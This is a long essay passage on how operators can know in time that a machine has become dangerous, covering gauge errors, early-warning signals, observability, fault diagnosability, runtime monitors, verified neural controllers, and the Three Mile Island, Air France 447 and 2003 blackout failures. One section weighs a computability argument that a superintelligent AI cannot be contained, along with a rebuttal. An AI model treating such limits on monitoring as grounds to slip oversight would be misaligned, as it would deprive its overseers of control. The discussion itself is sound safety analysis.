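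Berker's own objection is that the argument works only if what a person feels can differ radically from what he believes he feels, even when he reflects as well as anyone could. People who think that feelings are luminous would reject this. On their view, feeling cold is bound up with being disposed to believe that one feels cold, so the feeling and the belief fade together. The man would then never be confident that he felt cold after he had stopped feeling cold, and the margin would be unnecessary. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, allows that the argument may work for knowledge, so that we may know something without being able to know that we know it, but he denies that it extends straightforwardly to belief.

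Berker may well be right about feelings, but his objection does not apply to someone reading a gauge. The pressure in a boiler is not even partly a matter of what the stoker believes about it. It can rise while he is confident that it is steady, and the gauge can stick. So the premise that is hardest to defend for feelings is easy to defend for machines.

The rest of Williamson's argument matters less here. Nobody can say how wide the margin is for a person's feelings, and failing to know for a millisecond that one is cold harms no one. But an instrument's margin is usually measurable and sometimes large enough to matter.

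### A gauge that errs by two degrees

Suppose a machine becomes dangerous above 300 degrees. Its gauge can be wrong by up to 2 degrees in either direction, and the temperature is rising by 0.1 degrees a minute. When can the operator know the machine has passed 300?

If the gauge reads 301, the true temperature could be anything from 299 to 303, so the machine may still be safe. Because the gauge might be reading 2 degrees too high, only a reading above 302 proves that the temperature is above 300. But the gauge might instead be reading 2 degrees too low, in which case it doesn't pass 302 until the true temperature passes 304. Going from 300 to 304 at 0.1 degrees a minute takes 40 minutes.

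The operator could be luckier than this. If the gauge always reads *e* degrees too high (with *e* negative when it reads too low), proof arrives

(2 − *e*) / 0.1 = 20 − 10*e*

minutes after the crossing. That is immediately if the gauge reads 2 degrees high, and after 20 minutes if it is exactly right. Since he doesn't know *e*, he can't count on having proof in less than 40 minutes.

He may not need proof to act. If every error within the range is equally likely and he knows nothing else about the temperature, a reading of 301 makes it 75 per cent likely that the machine has passed 300. That is arguably reason enough to act, but he would be acting on a probability, without yet knowing that the crossing has happened. Taking more readings can narrow the range if the errors vary from one reading to the next, but if the gauge always reads 2 degrees low, a thousand readings will all have the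 same error.

If the maker fits an alarm that sounds when the reading reaches 298, it will never miss a crossing, because the gauge reads at least 298 when the true temperature is 300. But the alarm may sound much too early. If the gauge reads 2 degrees high, the alarm sounds at a true 296, 40 minutes before the temperature is due to reach 300. If the temperature then levels off at 297, the alarm was false. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much disruption they cause.

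| True temperature | Possible readings | Alarm set at 298 | Does the reading prove a crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 296 | 294 to 298 | May sound | No |
| 300 | 298 to 302 | Certain to sound | No |
| 302 | 300 to 304 | Certain to sound | Only if above 302 |
| Just above 304 | Just above 302 to just above 306 | Certain to sound | Yes |

So it is possible to guarantee that an alarm will sound in time even when we can't guarantee that the operator will know in time whether the machine has become dangerous. When the alarm sounds, he learns only that the temperature is at least 296. He can act on that if he is willing to stop a machine that may still be safe. Wiener asked for information about whether the danger point has come, but in this example the operator only needs to learn in time that it *may* have come.

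In general, if the limit is *L*, the gauge errs by up to *d*, and the temperature rises at a rate *r*, proof can come as late as 2*d*/*r* after the crossing. A gauge ten times as accurate would cut the 40 minutes to 4, but any error leaves some possible delay. An alarm set to sound at a reading of *L* − *d* never misses a crossing. If the machine takes *s* minutes to stop and keeps heating at the same rate until it does, the alarm must sound at a reading of *L* − *d* − *rs*, which is 297 for a ten-minute shutdown.

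As with a relief valve, though, the guarantee depends on accurate figures for the limit, the gauge's largest error and the rate of heating during a shutdown. Boeing's engineers had tests to support their figure of 40 inches, but an alarm set by that figure would not have helped anyone on flight 243.

### Signs that stability is running out

A gauge of this kind is little help when the danger is a loss of stability, because its reading can look normal until the machine fails. An operator can sometimes observe how the machine recovers from small disturbances. A ship that is close to capsizing rolls back slowly after each wave, and sailors treat an unusually slow roll as a warning.

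A simple model shows why this happens and what to measure. Let *x*(*n*) be how far the system is from its normal condition at step *n*, and suppose that

*x*(*n* + 1) = *a* *x*(*n*) + noise.

Here *a* is the fraction of a disturbance that survives to the next step, and the noise is a new random push at each step, with a mean of zero and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of *s*². If *a* is 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone after one step. If *a* is 0.9, losing half takes between six and seven steps. At *a* = 1 disturbances no longer die away, and above 1 they grow. The danger threshold is therefore *a* = 1, although *x* may be close to zero when the system reaches it.

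As *a* rises, old disturbances linger and pile up on top of new ones, so *x* wanders further from normal. One can work out how far. Each new push is independent of what came before, so variances add. If the variance of *x* has settled at some value *v*, then *v* = *a*²*v* + *s*², which gives

*v* = *s*² / (1 − *a*²).

The variance of *x* is 1.33*s*² at *a* = 0.5, 5.26*s*² at *a* = 0.9 and about 50*s*² at *a* = 0.99. Successive values of *x* also become more alike as *a* rises, because the correlation between each value and the next, called *autocorrelation*, equals *a*. An operator with a long enough record of *x* can estimate both the variance and the autocorrelation without knowing anything about the machinery that produced it.

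Measuring both helps because variance can rise for harmless reasons. If *a* stays at 0.5 but the typical size of the random pushes doubles, the variance rises to 5.33*s*², almost the same as if *a* had risen to 0.9 instead. Autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases because it stays at 0.5 in the first and rises to 0.9 in the second.

Scheffer and colleagues (2009) brought this idea to a wide audience in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, a review in *Nature*. They argued that systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may show the same general signs before they tip abruptly from one state into another, because recovery from disturbances slows near many kinds of tipping point. If so, an operator could get some warning even from a system that nobody has modelled well.

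Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth tested the idea on electricity grids in *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data* (2012). They looked for slowing recovery in two simulated power systems and in measurements from the grid of western North America on 10 August 1996, when it broke apart and about seven and a half million customers lost power. They found signs of it in both the simulations and the real measurements. This is encouraging, because a grid is a machine whose operators could act on a warning. But they chose the day because it ended in a blackout, and an operator can't learn from one such record how often the same signs appear on days when nothing goes wrong.

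In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems whose stability was not declining but which occasionally collapsed after an unlucky run of random pushes. Among the runs that ended in collapse, the usual warning statistics gave false positives more often than they should have. A series of pushes in the same direction can make a stable system collapse, and while it lasts it looks much like slow recovery. Studies that look back from famous collapses therefore tend to make the signals seem more reliable than they are. Such studies can show that variance rose before most collapses, but not how often a rise in variance leads to collapse.

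Estimating the variance takes time, too. From 100 readings, with normally distributed noise, the standard error of the estimate is about 18 per cent of the true value at *a* = 0.5 and about 44 per cent at *a* = 0.9, so the estimate becomes less precise as the machine nears the threshold. Collecting more readings improves it, but the machine may cross the threshold in the meantime. If a single large shock pushes the system across while *a* is still low, there may be nothing to detect beforehand.

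The gauge in the earlier example had a known maximum error, which made it possible to set an alarm that never missed. The error in an estimated variance has no such limit, so an alarm based on it can miss wherever it is set. To find out how reliable a warning a rise in variance gives, an operator needs records from many ordinary days.

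## When a design does guarantee that a crossing can be detected

Operators have to rely on weaker signs, such as rising variance, when nobody has a good model of the machine. With a correct model, the maker can determine mathematically, before building the machine, whether its outputs will reveal a dangerous change. He can't learn the machine's current state from the design alone, but he may be able to use the design to work out that state from instrument readings.

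### Working out the state from the outputs

A system is *observable* if someone who knows its design can work out its internal state from its outputs over time. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced this concept in 1960, according to the Rutgers lecture notes *Controllability and Observability*.

Suppose that *k* numbers describe the state of a machine, and that they change by fixed rules from one minute to the next. Collect the numbers in a column *x* and the rules in a matrix *A*, and let another matrix *C* record which of the numbers, or which sums of them, the sensors measure. Then

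*x*(*n* + 1) = *A* *x*(*n*) and *y*(*n*) = *C* *x*(*n*),

where *y*(*n*) stands for the readings at minute *n*. From the start, the readings are

*y*(0) = *C* *x*(0), *y*(1) = *CA* *x*(0), *y*(2) = *CA*² *x*(0), …

These are simultaneous equations with the starting state *x*(0) as the unknown. If they have only one solution, the operator can find *x*(0) and then apply *A* repeatedly to get the present state. With *k* unknowns he needs *k* independent equations, so he stacks *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*^(*k*−1) into one matrix and counts its independent rows, a number called the *rank*. The system is observable exactly when the rank is *k*. Higher powers of *A* never add another independent row.

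For example, a sealed tank might contain two gases. Gas P breaks down, so its pressure *p* halves every minute. A side reaction produces gas Q, whose pressure *q* grows by 10 per cent a minute. The tank bursts when the total pressure reaches 100, and its only sensor measures *p*. The matrix *A* has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1.1), *C* is the row (1, 0), and *CA* is (0.5, 0). Since *CA* is half of *C*, the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

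If *p* starts at 8 and *q* at 1, the reading falls below 0.01 within ten minutes. By then *q* has reached 2.6, and during the forty-ninth minute it passes 100 and the tank bursts. A tank with no Q would have given exactly the same readings throughout, so no analysis of them could have warned the operator. Gilbert (1963) described such systems as having modes of behaviour that nobody can determine by measuring the available outputs.

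Testing the tank through the same sensor doesn't help either. Kalman showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable (the inputs can steer it). An engineer who modelled the tank from experiments with the P sensor would get a model with one gas in it, and every further experiment with that sensor would confirm the model.

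Adding a sensor for *q* gives *C* the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are independent, so the rank is 2 and the operator can watch the danger grow. An ordinary pressure gauge would also have been enough on its own. It measures *p* + *q*, so *C* is (1, 1), *CA* is (0.5, 1.1), and the rank is again 2. With the same starting pressures, the gauge reads 9 and then 5.1. The operator solves *p* + *q* = 9 and 0.5*p* + 1.1*q* = 5.1, and finds that *p* was 8 and *q* was 1. Although the total pressure has just fallen by more than two-fifths, the operator can work out that it will rise again and burst the tank.

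This calculation needs accurate readings. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1, his figure for *q* can be wrong by 0.25, which he can tolerate. If P grew by 9 per cent a minute instead of halving, the rank would still be 2, but the same errors could make his figure for *q* wrong by about 21. So even when a system is observable, the operator's estimate can have a wide margin of error, at least until he has taken many more readings.

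He doesn't always need to know the whole state, either. Control engineers call a system *detectable* if any part of the state that the outputs don't reveal dies away by itself. If *q* were shrinking, the P sensor would still not detect it, but *q* would soon be negligible.

### Recognising a fault

Many machines become dangerous because of a sudden fault, such as a stuck valve, rather than because some quantity grows. Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, trace the theory of such faults partly to Johnson Controls, which was interested in heating and ventilation systems. These systems have few sensors, and their parts are hard to reach. Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan worked with one of the company's researchers and published their definition of diagnosability in 1995.

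A machine's *history* is the full sequence of commands, events and faults in its life. The operator sees the commands and the sensor readings but not the faults. A fault is *diagnosable* if there is some number *n* such that, once *n* steps have followed the fault, every history that fits what the operator has seen contains it. The operator can then be certain that the fault has occurred. A machine is diagnosable if every fault on a given list is diagnosable.

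The same *n* has to work for every occurrence of the fault. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system in which each error eventually changes the outputs, but they can look normal for any length of time before that. The observer always finds out, but there is no limit on how long it can take, and Wiener thought that finding out "sooner or later" might be too late.

For a small example, imagine a pump that pushes hot water through a valve. A controller keeps repeating four commands: open the valve, start the pump, close the valve, stop the pump. While the valve is open it may stick, and from then on it no longer responds. If the only sensor measures pressure at the pump, the operator will never find out, because the pressure is positive while the pump runs and zero while it doesn't, whatever the valve is doing. Add a flow sensor, and the readings over one cycle are:

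| Command | Pressure at the pump | Flow, sound valve | Flow, valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open valve | No | No | No |
| Start pump | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close valve | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stop pump | No | No | No |

After the command to close, water flows through a stuck valve but not through a sound one. A reading of flow at that point rules out every history with a sound valve, so the operator knows that the valve has stuck. The operator learns this at most two commands after the fault, so *n* = 2.

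If the controller stopped the pump *before* closing the valve, the flow sensor could not reveal a valve stuck open. Nothing flows with the pump off, so a working valve and a stuck one would give the same readings throughout the cycle. The small example in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, by Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996), uses this order of commands, and a valve stuck open can escape notice forever even though the system has both a pressure sensor and a flow sensor. In a larger heating system that they analysed, the controller closes the valve first, and a flow sensor alone was enough. They required detection only when the controller later gives a command that could expose the fault, because nobody can tell a stuck valve from an open one if the controller never tries to close it. A later paper, *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (1998), by Sampath, Lafortune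 and Teneketzis, warns that designing the controller separately from the diagnostic system can significantly affect whether faults can be diagnosed.

An engineer can check all this before building anything. Lafortune and colleagues describe a test that compares two copies of the model, one with the fault and one without, and checks whether both could keep producing the same outputs indefinitely. The test's running time grows only as a power of the number of states, but that number can be huge. Forty parts with two positions each, for example, have about a trillion joint states.

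If the machine passes, a program called a *diagnoser* can run alongside it. The diagnoser keeps a list of every state the machine could be in, with the faults that would have led there, and sounds an alarm when the same fault appears in every entry. Bollig proves that an alarm that always sounds within *D* steps of a fault, and never sounds falsely, exists exactly when the fault is diagnosable within *D* steps. As long as no fault has occurred, a single observer can also always be sure that there was none up to *D* steps ago.

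Whether *D* steps is soon enough depends on how quickly the fault does harm. For a power supply with a battery, *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) requires the alarm to come within the time the battery can supply power.

If harm immediately follows a fault, the operator needs to know about the fault before it occurs. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) calls a system *prognosable* if the observer always knows of a fault at least one step in advance. This is a stronger condition than diagnosability. With a flow sensor, the valve in the example is diagnosable but not prognosable, because it sticks without warning. One definition that Bollig offers for comparison requires only that the observer know that an error will eventually occur, not when it will occur.

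### Rules that a monitor can check

The operator may not need a model if the sensors directly show the quantity that matters. A *monitor* is a program that checks a machine's outputs against a rule as they arrive. The form of the rule determines whether the monitor can reach a verdict.

If a rule requires that the pressure never exceed 10 bar, the first reading above 10 breaks it, and nothing later can undo this. Computer scientists call rules of the form "this never happens" *safety* properties. A monitor can detect every violation of a safety property after finitely many observations, as *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) explains. However, *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out that, in general, nobody can establish from a program's behaviour so far that a bad thing will never happen.

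If the rule is that the valve eventually closes, by contrast, a monitor can see the rule kept when the valve closes, but it can never see the rule broken, because the valve might still close later. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives an example of a rule that no monitor can ever decide, which is that every request gets an acknowledgement. A monitor can never see this rule broken, because the latest request may still be acknowledged, or see it kept, because there may always be another request.

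Adding a deadline solves this problem. A valve that must close within 30 seconds of the command has failed if it is still open after 31. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have gone on believing that the bottles would sell eventually, because no sales figure would have proved him wrong. With a rule that no bottle stays in the warehouse for more than sixty days, he would have learned on the sixty-first day that something was wrong.

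A violation that happens at a definite moment is a useful warning only if it comes before the harm. "The boiler never bursts" is a safety property too, but it is violated only when the boiler bursts, which people nearby would notice without a monitor. To write a rule that gives useful warning, somebody must already know what to look for before the harm happens.

### What the guarantees assume

Observability and diagnosability are properties of a model, and the guarantee applies to the machine only if the model is correct. The calculation for the tank assumes that *q* grows by 10 per cent a minute and that there is no third gas. Diagnosability also depends on the list of faults. Sampath and colleagues assumed that only the valve and the controller could fail in their larger heating system, and that the controller never failed during operation. Boeing's engineers would have had to list short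 cracks joining up as a fault, and they had not thought of that possibility.

The sensors also have to work. A "flow" reading after the command to close proved that the valve had stuck only because nothing else on the list could cause that reading. A sensor stuck at "flow" could cause it too. Engineers can add such failures to the list, as the Michigan group did, and *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) defines diagnosability for unreliable sensors. In the valve example, the operator would then have to wait for one more command, the one that stops the pump, because only a working sensor would return to "no flow". This raises *n* from 2 to 3. If the valve and the sensor have both stuck, the operator learns only that the sensor has failed. The list must now also include every way the sensor can fail.

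So a maker who proves that a machine is diagnosable has proved that the operator will be able to recognise a fault within a fixed time if the model is right, the list is complete and the sensors behave as described. The maker still depends on tests and experience, as Boeing did, to know whether those conditions hold. But the proof tells him exactly which beliefs he needs to check, which he would not learn merely from making the machine.

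### Does computability theory rule out a guarantee?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no such guarantee is possible for a sufficiently capable AI, even in principle. Their argument rests on Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine in a finite time, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run for ever.

To see why, suppose someone had such a procedure. They could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then halts if the answer is "runs for ever" and loops for ever if the answer is "halts". The procedure would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

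Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm as follows:

1. Suppose that a procedure could determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* that does no harm while it runs. Write a new program that first runs *T* and then, if *T* halts, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm exactly when *T* halts.
4. So the procedure for harm would also settle whether *T* halts, for every *T*, which is impossible.

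Henry Gordon Rice had published a general version, now called *Rice's theorem*, in 1953. If some programs have a given property concerning what they compute and others lack it, no procedure can correctly sort every program by that property. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem for any property of a program, which is too broad, because some properties, such as the number of lines, can always be checked. To apply the theorem to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds, they assume that such a machine must be able to run any program. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

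The proof is valid, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge argued that people want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, whose behavior is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary programs. CSER concedes that a complex program may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

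A checker that can answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know" need never let a harmful program through, provided we run only the programs it labels safe. The theorem implies that such a checker will always reject some harmless programs too. Similarly, an operator who sets an alarm at 298 degrees for a limit of 300 accepts that it will sometimes sound when the limit hasn't been reached. Alfonseca and colleagues say that, at best, we will have to accept a small but positive rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but this is true only if stopping a safe program counts as an error.

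An interlock can also stop harm without predicting it. The program in the proof does its damage through one explicit instruction, so an interlock that blocked this instruction would contain the program perfectly, whether or not *T* ever halts. This is not a general solution, because real harm rarely comes as a single marked instruction. In those cases we can't recognise the harmful step, which is what Wiener meant by dangers without labels, and this problem has little to do with the halting problem.

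These results also don't affect the test for diagnosability, because they concern programs with unlimited memory. Bollig proves that, for models with finitely many states, a procedure can always determine whether an observer will learn what he needs to know, although the computation required grows extremely fast for complicated questions.

### Proofs about learned controllers

Engineers have proved some properties of *learned controllers*, which are neural networks that steer a physical machine. A neural network is a formula with many weights, which are adjusted during training. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading tool for such proofs, starts from the premise that testing alone cannot provide the guarantees these controllers need when safety is at stake.

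A verifier checks a whole range of inputs at once, whereas a test tries one at a time. Suppose one unit in the network computes 2*a* − *b* and replaces any negative result with zero. If *a* lies between 1 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, the result lies between 1 and 4. A verifier calculates bounds like these layer by layer. If the bounds on the final output exclude everything forbidden, no input in the range can produce a forbidden output. The best verifiers carry forward linear formulas instead of plain numbers, which keeps the bounds tighter.

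So far the proof covers only the network. When a network steers an aircraft, its output moves the aircraft, and the new position becomes its next input. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-dosing system, explains that tools can follow this loop only for a limited time, because small errors in the bounds compound. If each step made the range of possible positions 5 per cent too wide, the range would be about 130 times too wide after a hundred steps. The verifier would then probably be unable to rule out a collision, even for a safe aircraft.

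A guarantee without a time limit requires a different kind of proof, in which one finds a region that the machine can never leave. Take a machine that follows the rule

*x*(*n* + 1) = 0.5 *x*(*n*) + *u*(*n*),

where the disturbance *u* always lies between −1 and 1. If *x* is between −2 and 2 now, it will be between −2 and 2 at the next step, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. A machine that starts in this region and becomes dangerous at 3 will therefore never become dangerous, and its operator has no crossing to detect, provided that the disturbance stays within its limits. A function that marks out such a region is called a *barrier certificate*.

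*Vancomycert* also describes a method that starts with a set of permitted actions already proved safe for all time. A verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses from this set. Researchers have demonstrated the method on benchmark problems in airborne collision avoidance.

The main obstacle is size. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, note that exact methods can be difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. They train the controller together with its certificate, instead of training it first and trying to verify it afterwards. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial covers a similar approach that repeatedly uses a verifier to search for counterexamples and adjusts training to account for them. Nonlinear machines, whose response isn't proportional to what acts on them, make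 the proof harder still. *Closing the Loop* (September 2026) investigates whether one scalable method can handle both the network and the machine it controls.

All these proofs need equations for how the machine and its surroundings behave, and an exact description of the states to avoid. Engineers can write these down for two aircraft that must keep their distance, or for the concentration of a drug in the blood. Nobody has them for an AI model that writes software and uses the internet. Alfonseca and colleagues make a related argument that is better than their theorem. They point out that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, but that the machines they are worried about would take the state of the world as their input.

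## Whether the instruments show the danger itself

A proof that operators can recognise a fault depends on every sensor measuring what the designer thinks it measures. Most instruments measure something that accompanies the danger, because the danger is hard to measure directly. A car's fuel gauge typically measures the height of a float in the tank, and the driver infers how far he can still go. He is usually right, but if the float sticks, the dial will still look normal.

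### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cooled its core with water kept under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the water circuit and partly full of steam, regulated the pressure. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank let some steam out. If that valve failed to close, the operators could shut a second valve in the same pipe, called the block valve, which worked throughout the accident at the plant in 1979.

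At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The pressure in the reactor circuit rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open. A reactor core keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so this one still needed the water that was now escaping through the valve.

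The control room had a light for the relief valve. According to the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, the light showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, not whether the valve had closed. The valve normally closed when the power went off, so the light was a reliable guide except when the valve stuck open, which was when the operators most needed to know its position. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes that the instruments indicated to the staff that the valve was closed.

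The operators also misjudged how much water was left. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument showed the level of coolant in the core. The operators went by the level in the pressurizer, which was high, so they assumed that water covered the core.

A little algebra shows how the pressurizer can fill while the plant is losing water. Let *W* be the volume of liquid water in the whole system, *V* the volume of the circuit outside the pressurizer, and *S* the volume of any steam in that circuit. The circuit then holds *V* − *S* of water and the pressurizer holds the rest, so (ignoring changes in density) the water in the pressurizer is

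*P* = *W* − (*V* − *S*) = *W* + *S* − *V*.

Normally there is no steam outside the pressurizer, so the volume of water in the pressurizer falls by a litre for every litre the circuit loses. But with the relief valve open, the pressure fell until water in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. If 10 cubic metres of water escaped while 12 cubic metres of steam formed, the gauge would rise as if the plant had gained 2 cubic metres of water.

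About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced more water into the circuit. The operators saw the pressurizer filling up. They had learned in training not to let it fill completely, because the steam at the top cushions changes in pressure. Within a few minutes they shut down one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other. The circuit actually had too little water, though their response would have made sense if it had too much.

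Soon after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps were shaking badly because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The operators switched off two of them and then, less than half an hour later, the other two. At 6:22 a.m. the staff closed the block valve, after the relief valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. By then the top of the core was out of the water and the fuel's own heat was destroying it.

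Other readings could have shown the operators sooner that the relief valve was open. The pipe leading from the valve had a temperature sensor, and the plant's procedure listed a reading above 200°F as a symptom of an open valve. The Kemeny Commission found that the temperature had reached 285°F. The operators discounted this reading because a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident and they were used to high temperatures there. The tank that collected the escaping steam overfilled, and its safety disc burst about 15 minutes into the accident.

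The best evidence came from two ordinary gauges, which showed the coolant's pressure and temperature. Anyone who looked up the two readings in a steam table would have found that the water in the circuit was boiling, and therefore that the pressurizer level no longer meant what it usually meant. The operators had to think of this themselves while more than a hundred alarms went off. Nobody had told them that a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months before, with similarly misleading results.

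NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the Three Mile Island accident, lists six failures, the first of which concerns the backup water supply to the steam generators. Both lines were closed off when the accident began. An operator had checked that the backup pumps were running, but nobody discovered for about eight minutes that closed valves were blocking the water. The panel had lights showing the valves' true position, though a maintenance tag covered one of them. So an operator can rely on an indirect sign, such as running pumps, even when a direct indication is available.

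Afterwards the NRC required plants to show the actual position of their relief valves, using either a detector on the valve or a measurement of flow in the pipe behind it. It also required instruments for recognising that a core was short of cooling. One of these shows the margin to boiling,

*m* = *T*_boil(*p*) − *T*,

where *T* is the temperature of the coolant and *T*_boil(*p*) is the temperature at which water boils at the present pressure *p*. When *m* reaches zero, steam can form in the circuit and the operator should stop trusting the pressurizer level. This is a clever remedy, because it monitors the condition under which the older gauge can be believed.

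### Air France 447

A wing stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The air stops following the wing's upper surface, and the wing loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at about 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The times and figures below come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the French accident investigation authority, the BEA, which reconstructed the flight from its recorders.

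The A330's displays did not show its pilots the angle of attack. Normally they didn't need it, since the flight computers would not let the aircraft stall even if a pilot pulled the stick all the way back. If the computers lost reliable speed data, however, they dropped this protection and left the pilots with a stall warning. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, a synthetic voice called out "STALL, STALL", followed by a sound like a cricket.

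The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to give a valid reading. So, largely to prevent false warnings, the designers had the system treat the angle as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. The stall warning could not sound then, so a pilot who heard no warning could not tell whether the angle was safe or the computers had no valid reading.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The stall warning sounded twice within the next ten seconds, for less than a second each time. According to the BEA, the first warnings should have continued until about 2:10:15, and the warning should have sounded again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. The warning sounds when the wing's angle to the airflow exceeds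 a threshold, which depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. The blocked probes were probably giving such low speeds that the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, much higher than the actual angle.

At 2:10:51 the warning started again, with the angle of attack at around 6 degrees, and this time it continued for 54 seconds without a break. The pilot kept pulling the nose up. When the captain came back from his rest at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute, and in the next few seconds the angle of attack passed 40 degrees. The probes had cleared by then, and all three measured speeds had agreed shortly before. But the probes faced forwards, and the air was now coming from far below. The measured speeds dropped too low to count as valid, and the warning stopped.

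The warning stopped because the stall had become so deep. Half a minute later the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle decreased, the speeds became valid again, and the warning came back. It came back ten times in all before the crash. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose up, which increased the angle and silenced the warning. Anyone who judged his actions by that warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

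It is less clear that the warning's stopping and starting changed the outcome. The warning had sounded correctly for 54 seconds without anybody acting on it. BEA thinks the stopping and starting may have made it considerably harder for the captain to work out what was happening, but that it was doubtless already too late to recover when he arrived. The warning's strange behaviour probably matters more as a lesson about design than as an explanation of this crash.

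The crew had other evidence. Soon after the captain returned, the nose was pointing up, the engines were close to full power and the aircraft was falling fast, which is hard to explain except by a stall. A computer could also estimate the angle of attack without the speed probes, though pilots wouldn't do the calculation in a falling aircraft. In the last recorded moment, the aircraft was moving over the ground at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, so its path sloped down at roughly 45 degrees. Its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon. Ignoring wind and the slight roll, the air was therefore meeting the wings at about 45 + 16 = 61 degrees. BEA suggested that showing pilots the angle of attack and the aircraft's energy would probably help them make sense of the warning.

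European regulators first dealt with the ice by ordering airlines in August 2009 to replace one type of probe on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. This makes the loss of speed data rarer but does not change the logic of the stall warning. The BEA recommended that the European regulator review how the warning works at very low measured speeds. By 2012, according to a discussion between Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) on a pilots' forum, the European design code said that a stall warning, once begun, "must continue until the angle of attack is reduced" to about the angle at which the warning began. Owain Glyndwr read this as effectively prohibiting a cut-off based on speed. Such a rule governs the approval of new designs, so it did not by itself change the A330s already flying.

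The rule addresses the fault by requiring evidence that the angle has come down before a warning stops, so a missing measurement can't cancel the warning. If the sensors really have failed, though, the warning may continue after the danger has passed. The rule also doesn't help if the measurements become invalid *before* the danger begins, because there is then no warning to continue.

### The blackout of August 2003

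On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across eight American states and parts of Canada. It left 50 million people without power (Shepard, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, 2003). The two governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which published its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* in 2004. Much of the report concerns the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, Ohio.

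FirstEnergy's operators depended on a program that, according to IT World Canada, signaled events on their equipment visually and audibly. Nobody can watch every line in a large network, so the operators waited for the program to alert them. It failed at about 14:14, according to BTW Media's account of the inquiry. The program had stalled while processing an alarm, new alarms piled up behind it, and the operators received no alarm about the failure.

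For a while the silence was misleading but not false, because the grid stayed within its operating limits until shortly before 15:05. Even a working program might have had little of importance to report. Then three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:06 a fourth line, Sammis-Star, shut down, and the failures then spread too fast for anyone to stop.

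The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, mentions that one FirstEnergy operator was worried about low voltage as early as 13:13 and asked for help supporting it. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly gone out, but FirstEnergy had received no alarm for it. Shepard (2003), in *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*, reports that the regional coordinating body, the Midwest Independent Transmission System Operator, had at least three conversations with FirstEnergy as the trouble grew. But the control room did not conclude that its own computers were at fault until about 15:45.

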